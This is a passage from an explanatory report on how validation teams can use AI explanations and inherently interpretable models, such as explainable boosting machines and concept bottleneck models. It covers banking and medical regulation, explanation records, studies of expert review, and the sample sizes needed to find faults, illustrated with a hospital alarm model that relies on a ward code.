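| 4. Replication | How can we prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, analyse all the data, and examine the model and its parameters | The team validating a solvency model |

At the hospital, observation might mean reading a sheet that lists the ward code among the inputs. A justification given to a doctor might be that high lactate raised the alarm. An approximation could be an estimate of how many points the ward code contributes for each patient. For replication, the validators would need the training code, the patient records and the finished model. The ACPR's "justification" differs slightly from the ISO/IEC term, since it can be a simplified version of a deeper explanation and so may identify causes that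 actually affected the decision.

Dupont and colleagues give level 4 to the validation team for models that calculate solvency margins, the capital a firm needs to absorb losses. Auditors in their examples get level 3. The level depends on both the recipient and the risk, so the table does not mean that validators of every banking model should get level 4. The same type of model can also be explained at different levels. A decision tree allows a level 4 explanation if the reader sees every branch, but someone told only that the model is a tree with certain inputs has a level 1 explanation.

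Replication depends mostly on access. By reviewing the code and data, the hospital's team could confirm how the developers trained the model and whether the ward code was an input. The team still could not interpret the parameters of a large neural network, but Dupont and colleagues intend level 4 to supplement the other three, so the team would use explanation methods as well. Dupont and colleagues also recommend testing the model as a black box during audits, by comparing it with a rival model and running it on data the auditor chooses.

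A bank has to prepare for this level of review. Dupont and colleagues say that software dependencies, the outside code a model relies on, are an important obstacle to the deeper levels. They also warn that a retrained model may make a different decision on the same input, and advise firms to archive every version they use.

*Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that existing guidance on model risk often implies a need for explainability without stating it. Complex AI models can be hard to explain, and current explanation methods may be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability where a model performs better, if the bank adds suitable safeguards. The validation team would then have more testing to do, and the bank would face limits on how it uses the model.

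In the United States, the standard reference for years was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It asked validators to assess whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. It expected vendors to supply evidence explaining the design and intended use of the models they sold. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. Neither text prescribes an explanation method, but to judge whether an opaque credit model is conceptually sound, a validator still needs some account of how it uses its inputs.

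In supervisory statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority sets out its expectation that banks have their models independently validated. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital. It lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates a model's complexity. A model that is hard to explain may therefore face closer scrutiny, but the statement does not specify which explanations validators should get.

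### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on evidence of performance and on what users know about a device. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data and its validation in their applications, including how well it performs for different groups of patients. It also recommends that they tell users about the device's limitations. These recommendations for device review do not oblige manufacturers to give validators explanations of individual predictions.

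The FDA set out its general view in 2024 in guiding principles on transparency, written with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles describe transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including its logic "when available". A manufacturer can therefore be open about a model's intended use, data and performance even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Results broken down by ward could reveal poor performance on a quiet ward, but not the effect of renumbering the wards later.

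US law gives some developers a reason to explain individual recommendations. Certain clinical decision support software falls outside device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That explanation is meant for the treating clinician rather than validators.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main explanation duties on providers, who develop high-risk systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people assigned to human oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of available tools, and to disregard or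 override it.

In many high-risk uses, Article 86 lets people significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that the bank used a credit score and that existing debts were a major factor.

Validators get more from the Act's technical documentation, which must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and testing procedures. The provider prepares this for the authorities and outside assessors who check compliance. In one of the Act's assessment procedures, an outside assessor can also get access to the trained model, but only when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A hospital that wants its own validators to have such access should put it in the contract.

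An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026) gives providers more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain existing EU safety laws.

### The ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation analysis

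ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 would give validators a more direct reason to use explanations, but would not require them to. It divides verification and validation analysis into formal methods (which try to prove properties of a system mathematically), simulation and evaluation, and places explanation methods under evaluation. Its examples include SHAP, LIME, saliency maps, partial dependence plots (which show how the average output changes with an input) and explainability testing with users. An annex covers the qualitative evaluation of explainability.

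In the draft, ISO/IEC also expect the results of this analysis to suggest additional test cases. If an explanation indicated that the runway network relied on grass, for instance, the team could test the network on desert runways. The team may repeat the analysis during development and after deployment. An organisation may use any of the three approaches or combine them, so it could follow the draft without using an explanation method.

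Part 3 of the 42119 series is still unpublished. The first draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO (2026) lists the second as DTS 42119-3.2. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. It contains requirements and guidance for choosing tests according to risk. A hospital can cite Part 2 in a contract, but will have to write the terms for explanations itself.

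## The explanations a validation team must receive

The most useful term the hospital can put in its contract is a requirement that the supplier deliver a standard record for every prediction the component explains. A chart of the five most important inputs is not enough, because nobody could reproduce it six months later or tell how much to rely on it.

### The explanation record

The table shows an invented record for the patient on a quiet ward whose score of 45 raised no alarm.

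| Field | Entry | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3, trained on 4 May | A retrained model may score the same patient differently |
| Input | All 100 values as the model received them at 02:10, including the ward code | Staff may correct the values later |
| Output | Score 45, no alarm | The explanation has to account for this number |
| Explanation | Starting point 32 (average score of the reference patients); lactate +14; heart rate +8; other clinical inputs +7; ward code −15; other administrative inputs −1 | The ward code's effect is open to inspection, and the figures add up to 45 |
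| Reference data | 500 patients drawn at random from all wards, saved as file R4 | Other reference patients could change the explanation |
| Method settings and random seed | Program version, 2,000 model runs, seed 812 | Another team can repeat the calculation exactly |
| Estimate of error | 1 point either way between repeated runs; within 2 points of the true effect on models with a planted ward effect | Readers can tell a real effect from noise |
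| Expected pattern | Two ward doctors, before seeing the score: lactate and heart rate raise it; administrative inputs change it by less than 5 points | A surprise stands out |

This record should stop the team. The doctors expected less than 5 points from administrative inputs, and the ward code took away 15.

Suppliers are likely to leave out the reference data, and the record is hard to interpret without them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in what they substitute for an input treated as absent. The version that substitutes zero ranked the inputs differently from versions that use values from real data. A ward code effect of −15 therefore means little without knowing which patients the method used for comparison.

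Many methods try only a random selection of the possible changes to the input, and the random seed is the number that fixes this selection. Keeping the seed lets the team reproduce a record, and changing it shows how much of the result is due to chance. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring this variation over repeated runs and listing other sources of uncertainty with each explanation, such as the use of synthetic data or low confidence in the prediction. Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the method makes every time, so the record also needs the method's error measured on models with a planted fault.

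The doctors should write down the pattern they expect before they see the score or the explanation. Sokol and Flach point out that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs, and that people who already agree with a prediction rarely care about the reasoning behind it. The doctors should name the inputs, directions and sizes they expect, since "clinically plausible" would fit almost any pattern. The written expectation is meant to flag surprises, and a match does not show that the explanation is faithful.

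### Why validators need a rationale

The explanation field must contain a rationale, meaning the causes that actually affected the score. Suppose the supplier instead sends the sentence "The score is below 50 because temperature and oxygen level are normal." This is a justification, because both values are normal and a doctor might accept them as grounds for a low score. A validator who read only this sentence would pass the case and miss that the ward code lowered the score by 15 points.

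The sentence would still be a justification if the model ignored temperature altogether, so the supplier could offer it without being dishonest. As ISO/IEC (2025) define it, a rationale can also cover a whole system, identifying causes that can affect past or future decisions. The hospital needs this wider kind of rationale too, because it has not renumbered its wards yet.

The team can check a claimed rationale with a swap test. If the score rises to about 60 when the team replaces the patient's ward code with that of a busier ward, the record was right about the ward code. If the score stays at 45 when the team raises the temperature to 39 degrees, the supplier's sentence probably wasn't a rationale. Bed type may also reveal the ward, so the team should change it together with the ward code.

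### Matching the form to the question

ISO/IEC list six forms of explanation. The table gives each one a question that it could help the hospital answer.

| Form | Example at the hospital | Validation question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | The ward code lowers this score by 15 points | How large is the effect, and how many patients does it touch? |
| Visual | A curve of the score against lactate | Does the score rise smoothly with lactate, or jump somewhere odd? |
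| Textual | A sentence giving the main causes of an alarm | Will a nurse understand the alarm correctly? |
| Structured | A decision tree or a list of if-then rules | Is there a combination of values for which the alarm never sounds? |
| Example-based | The training patients most similar to this one | Did the model learn this from mislabelled or unusual records? |
| Interactive | A screen where the validator changes inputs and watches the score | Why did this patient's alarm fail to sound? |

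Each form can hide something. Sokol and Flach give the example of a fixed display that always lists the strongest factors, even when the user wants to know about another one. If the ward code ranked sixth and the display stopped at five, the validators would not see it. Sokol and Flach also note that people cannot read charts with more than three spatial dimensions, so a chart might miss an effect that depends on ward, bed type and time of night together. An interactive screen avoids some of these limits, but it leaves no record of what the validator found unless the software logs every change the validator tries.

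*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar trade-off when it tested several types of explanation with radiologists, for a system that grades how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check individual lesions and so catch local errors, but did not show how the system classified the cancer overall. A more abstract type exposed errors in the overall decision-making, although the radiologists found it hard to interpret and not very useful. They most trusted the type that followed clinical reasoning most closely.

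Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* said that attributions improved their understanding of a model more than counterfactuals or rules did, with average agreement of 0.74 against 0.55 and 0.52. These ratings of their own understanding don't show that attributions helped anyone find a fault. A hospital that asked its doctors which form of explanation they liked best could therefore discard the one that reveals the fault.

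However the explanations are displayed, the supplier should also deliver the underlying values in a machine-readable file, with one row for each patient and input. For a heat map, the file should contain the value at each point of the image, and for a sentence, the list of causes behind it. If 3,000 test patients score between 35 and 65, a short program can count those with a ward effect of 5 points or more and group them by ward. After retraining, the team can rerun the same cases with the same reference data and seed and compare the two files, instead of reading 3,000 charts for each version.

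The team should log its own verdicts in the same way. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, each review produced a structured entry with the case, the prediction, the version of the explanation, the reader's decision and confidence, and the times. The hospital could use such a log to calculate how often its reviewers notice faults.

### How experts read explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues provide the best-known evidence on how often experts notice faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the age of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at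 38.

Eleven data scientists did the task, each with a printed tutorial. Six used a readable model shown as one curve per input, and five used SHAP charts of a less readable model. On average they found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question aimed at each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but only four questioned the jump at age 38, and only one noticed three labels for the same kind of federal employee. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

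Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. The charts were also hard to read. One participant, trying to judge the size of each contribution from a SHAP chart, asked whether calipers were needed. With a machine-readable file of the numbers, the participant could have read the sizes directly.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but not their confidence that the explanations were reasonable or that the model was ready for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated it ready. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant.

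This is strong evidence that people with technical training can still trust a display they cannot read. It does not show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems, since nobody did the task without one. Unlike a validation team, the participants were also new to the data and had little time. Experience helped somewhat, as people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Users of the readable model also read their charts more accurately than users of SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false.

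Later studies added the missing comparison with readers who get no explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. All of them saw an AI model's predictions, and half also saw a heat map explaining them. According to PSNet, a US patient safety site, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI, and the AI was systematically biased in three of the cases they later saw with it. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that the explanations did not help them recognise the biased models. The clinicians were diagnosing patients, though, and validators looking for bias might do better.

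Oliveira e Silva's team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, some without an explanation, and did not know which version they were seeing. None of the versions made their decisions reliably more accurate, but explanations tended to make them more confident. The three versions with the largest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, compared with no explanation. The professionals were no more accurate than the other participants. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations people would find clear, so a validation team cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by how clear it seems.

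In another experiment, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more positive result. In a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

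On balance, these studies give the hospital no reason to assume that its experts will notice a fault just because it is in front of them. They provide less evidence about how well experts perform when their only task is to look for faults, so the hospital should measure that itself.

### Safeguards for the review

The written expectations in the record are the first safeguard. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators compared SHAP, LIME and a third explanation, called a confounder, for models that predict how students will perform. In one comparison, 40 per cent preferred the confounder and 30 per cent each preferred SHAP and LIME. In another, 80 per cent trusted SHAP most. The educators tended to trust whichever explanation matched their own beliefs about why students succeed or fail. Writing those beliefs down first stops a reader from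 deciding afterwards that they had expected a surprising result, although it does not remove the beliefs.

The readers also need records from sound models for comparison. If a doctor flags 12 of 20 records from a model with a planted ward effect and 11 of 20 from a model without one, the flags barely distinguish the two models. To make a sound model, the engineers can shuffle the ward codes among the training patients, along with bed type and anything else that reveals the ward, and then retrain. The ward code still appears in the record, but the model has learned nothing useful from it. A flag should count only if the reader names the right input.

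Finally, readers should not know which model they are looking at. The record includes the model version, so somebody outside the review has to replace it with a code until the verdicts are in. The readers should also work separately before they discuss a case. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* offers a small precedent for withholding information from readers. The study gave clinicians false explanations for ten cases without telling them that the explanations were false. It made these explanations by shuffling which contribution belonged to which input, and had experts check that none was accidentally plausible.

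Extra material can weaken these safeguards. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) concluded that additions such as histograms and profiles of similar candidates could persuade people that a biased model was fair. The 83 participants were crowd workers, so the effect on validators may be smaller. The hospital can still show readers only the material that answers a validation question.

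### How many explanations to review

A program can count the ward effects in every record, because the team already suspects the ward code. People need to read individual records to find faults that nobody has thought of, and they can read only a sample.

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the fault shows in the record, *d* the probability that a reviewer notices it in such a case, and *n* the number of cases drawn at random. Each case reveals the fault with probability *qd*, so the reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *qd*, and misses it in all *n* cases with probability (1 − *qd*)^*n*. The chance of noticing the fault at least once is therefore:

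1 − (1 − *qd*)^*n*

| Share of cases showing the fault (*q*) | Chance of noticing it (*d*) | Cases needed for a 95 per cent chance (*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 2% | 50% | 299 |
| 2% | 42%, the average of 2.5 problems in 6 found by Kaur's participants | 358 |
| 2% | 9%, the rate for the problem that only 1 in 11 found | 1,647 |
| 20% | 50% | 29 |

A quick estimate of *n* is 3 divided by *qd*. The figures from Kaur's participants are only a rough guide, because they were answering pointed questions about charts, not reading random records. The hospital can estimate *d* better from its own readers' results on planted faults. At three minutes a record, 299 cases take one person about 15 hours.

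A review that finds no faults does not rule out rare ones. With *d* at 50 per cent, reviewing 299 cases gives only a 26 per cent chance of finding a fault that appears in 1 case in 500. If the component hides the fault altogether, *q* is zero and reading more explanations will not reveal it.

The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a reader who misses the fault in one case may still notice it in the next. Suppose half the readers recognise this kind of fault every time and the other half never do. The average *d* is still 50 per cent, but one reader with 299 cases has only about a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault. Two readers who each read the same 149 cases have a 71 per cent chance, for about the same total effort. When readers differ this much, adding a reader with different expertise helps more than adding cases.

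Targeted sampling works better when the team has a good idea of where a fault would show. If the affected 2 per cent of patients are all on a ward that holds a tenth of the hospital's patients, the fault shows in 20 per cent of that ward's records, and 29 cases are enough instead of 299. The team can also target scores near 50, small wards and records that contradict the doctors' expectations. But if the guess is wrong, a targeted sample may contain no affected patients, and even if it is right, the sample does not show how common the fault is across the hospital. The hospital should therefore draw its random sample first and use the remaining hours to check the places it suspects.

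## Choosing a model that can be read directly

A team that reviews explanations of an opaque model has to allow for faults in both the model and the explanations. An inherently interpretable model avoids faulty explanations because its explanation is the calculation itself. The hospital's first design decision, made before validation, is therefore whether to use such a model or to keep an opaque one and explain it afterwards.

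### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The inputs are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and each *f* is a curve or a set of steps that converts one input into a contribution. The starting point is *β*₀, and the expected outcome is E[*y*]. The function *g* sets the scale on which the contributions add up. Suppose the contributions at the hospital add up directly to the score, so *g* changes nothing.

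An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose curves consist of many small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation as free software in *InterpretML*. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study of multiple sclerosis, explains that training adjusts the curve for one input at a time, and only slightly at each step, so the order of the inputs does not matter. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which a validator can view as heat maps.

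In this invented example, the hospital's validators would see a curve that rises with the lactate level and, for the ward code, one step per ward.

| Ward | Share of patients | Points the ward code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Short-stay surgery | 20% | −15 |
| Orthopaedics | 25% | −4 |
| General medicine | 30% | 0 |
| Respiratory | 25% | +16 |

The steps average zero across all patients, so each one is a difference from the average. A patient who scores 45 on short-stay surgery would score 60 on general medicine with the same blood values. If the hospital gave the old respiratory code to short-stay surgery, every patient there would gain 31 points. The validators can calculate these differences from the chart without running the model, and the figures contain no estimation error.

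The chart can still understate the influence of the ward. If bed type and the time between nursing observations also indicate the ward, training may divide the effect among them. The model might then subtract 4 points for the ward code, 4 for bed type and 3 for the time between observations. Each is within the clinicians' tolerance of 5, but together they subtract 11. The team should add up the effects of all the inputs that could reveal the ward before applying the tolerance.

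Many medical models add up contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, and then convert the total into a probability, so the same contribution changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting risk. A ward effect of −0.6 in log-odds lowers a 50 per cent risk to 35 per cent, but a 10 per cent risk only to about 6 per cent. A tolerance in percentage points therefore has to be checked near the alarm threshold, where the effect can change a decision.

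*Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) points out that EBMs can include spurious pairs involving redundant inputs, and that one input can dominate all the pairs. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the heat maps are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the field, and proposes a model that restricts each pair to a simple smooth bump. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with pairs.

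### The pneumonia model

The best-known fault found by reading a model comes from a mid-1990s research project on pneumonia. The project trained models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. However, a less accurate system that learned if-then rules had produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

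Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients with asthma who needed that treatment.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low risk because they too received aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

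Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, reanalysed one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
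| LogitBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model with pairs was probably about as accurate as those networks.

Its asthma chart also falsely showed asthma lowering the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower it too, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which summarises a talk by Caruana, the 1990s researchers had missed the problem with chest pain because their system had learned no rule about it.

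The heart rate chart showed that the training data contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal heart rates as zero, as they had for 91 per cent of patients. If a hospital had given the model actual heart rates, most would have fallen within this gap.

Caruana's team already knew about the asthma problem, so finding it again is weak evidence that reading a model reveals unsuspected faults. The findings on chest pain and heart rate are better evidence, although the team did not confirm its explanation for the chest pain pattern. Accuracy tests on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. A swap test might have exposed it, because with only 46 inputs a team could have varied each one in an opaque model and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The additive model still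 has the advantage that its charts are complete, while a swap test shows an input's effect only for the patients and values that the team tries.

Validators can also have engineers repair an additive model. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. At the hospital, engineers could set the ward code's steps to zero and rerun the accuracy tests. Retraining without the ward code is riskier, because the curves for bed type and observation times may change to reproduce its effect.

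Validators have to compare each chart with the model's intended use, because whether a pattern is a fault depends on that use. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the care that patients normally receive. The model needs repair only if doctors use it to choose treatment.

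### Concept bottleneck models for images

Additive models work when each input means something by itself, but a single pixel does not. A concept bottleneck model adds a readable stage between the image and the prediction. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as a model with two parts, where the first estimates which concepts from a fixed list are present, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and the second predicts the answer from those estimates, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

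A chest X-ray model might estimate "enlarged heart" at 0.9 and "fluid around the lungs" at 0.8, and predict heart failure from the two. A radiologist could check both estimates against the image and correct them. To train such a model, developers need images that experts have labelled with every concept.

The weakness of a concept model is leakage, in which its concept estimates carry information beyond the concepts they name. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a real network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A concept model could hide the same shortcut in the decimals of its estimates. It might estimate "enlarged heart" at 0.91 on portable X-rays and 0.90 on others. A radiologist would find both estimates accurate, but the second part of the model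 could treat the difference as a sign of severe illness.

Developers can test for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy beyond the maximum possible from the true concepts. If that maximum is 85 per cent and the model reaches 89 per cent, the model must be using other information. Nobody knows the true maximum in practice, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two simple classifiers, one on the experts' labels and one on the model's estimates. If the second does better, the estimates contain information that the labels lack.

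One remedy is to round each estimate to yes or no before the second part uses it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that some leakage can remain even then. Leakage can also mean that correcting an estimate by hand makes the prediction worse, because a radiologist who replaces 0.91 with 1 erases the hidden information the prediction depended on.

A low leakage score is not enough to pass a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four designs once each and measured leakage as how much more the estimated concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A validator should first confirm that the design predicts the answer only from its concepts, and then measure leakage.

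### Rudin's argument and the objections

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten and readers cannot tell which, they have little reason to trust the explanation of any given case. Developers also have to debug two models, the original and the explanation, instead of one.

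Rudin adds that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

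Rudin proposes two mandates. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. A hospital could put the weaker version in a contract without waiting for a law.

Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest for single decisions, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole, where one wrong explanation can do harm. Validators can use an imperfect method if they know how often it misses a planted fault. Rudin herself writes that an explanation of an opaque model would have been enough to reveal the "portable" problem.

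An interpretable model can also be too large to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms. Reading 4,000 terms at one minute each would take about 67 hours. The team instead showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. This helps explain individual predictions but could miss a fault in a less prominent term.

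Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, that many organisations lack the staff, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy. She considers the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is more permissive. Its *Task 3* recommends interpretable models where possible, especially for social or demographic data, but accepts an opaque model if the organisation has considered the risks and has suitable tools to explain the model.

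### How much accuracy readable models lose

On tabular data, a model that can be read directly usually performs only slightly worse than the boosted trees that hospitals already use, but the gap is larger against the newest models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated comparison on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning on about 10 datasets out of 11. *TabAbax* (2026) gives more recent results.

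| Method | Elo | How much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

The ratings imply that tuned XGBoost would beat a tuned EBM on about two datasets in three, though often by a small margin. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.880, the average errors suggest very roughly 0.885 for XGBoost and 0.905 for the best method available. Many of the top methods are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. The ratings imply that one method, Kumo-Tabular, would beat the EBM on about 99 datasets in 100. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference in performance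 on structured data is therefore more accurate for the models of 2018 than for those of 2026.

Erickson and colleagues chose datasets suited to a random split into training and test data, so their results do not show how models perform when conditions change, such as after the hospital renumbers its wards. An EBM with its ward effect removed could then do better than a more accurate model that still relies on the ward code.

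The loss also depends on the task. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. If low blood pressure were dangerous only with both high lactate and recent surgery, a model limited to pairs of inputs could not fully represent the danger. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. Since an alarm is a decision between two classes, the hospital should try several methods.

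For images, the loss of accuracy depends on the list of concepts. If the list omits something that matters for the diagnosis, the model must either work without it or get it through leakage. A concept model that is as accurate as an opaque one may therefore no longer be readable, so developers should report accuracy and leakage together. The ICO expects opaque models to be the most effective for classifying images, recognising speech and spotting anomalies in video.

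A model that can be read directly can use text if the text is first turned into columns of a table. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model did this by including summaries of doctors' notes among its inputs. A validator could see how the model used those columns, but not whether the summaries had left out something important. This approach suits predictions from text, but it cannot replace a system that writes text, because an additive model produces only a number.

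### Whether people catch a transparent model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on. Both groups saw the same predictions. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

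People who saw a formula with just two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. They suggest that the extra figures distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

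The participants were laypeople correcting single predictions, while validators judge a whole model. The researchers' own work was closer to validation. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed test apartments to expose the flaw. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The hospital's validators can do the same with the ward chart by creating test patients who differ only in their ward.

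Transparency does not guarantee that experts will see a flaw. Data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed problems even in curves like those of an EBM. The hospital should have its validators read all the charts first and list tests based on what they see. Later, when the validators write down what they expect for individual patients, the hospital should hide the charts and have a program flag unusual combinations of inputs.

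### When to choose a readable model

The hospital should choose a readable model if:

- its inputs are columns in a table whose meaning clinicians understand
- it trains the model itself, or can specify the type of model in the contract
- the validators have time to read every chart
- the readable model clears the minimum accuracy that the hospital sets when it makes the final choice

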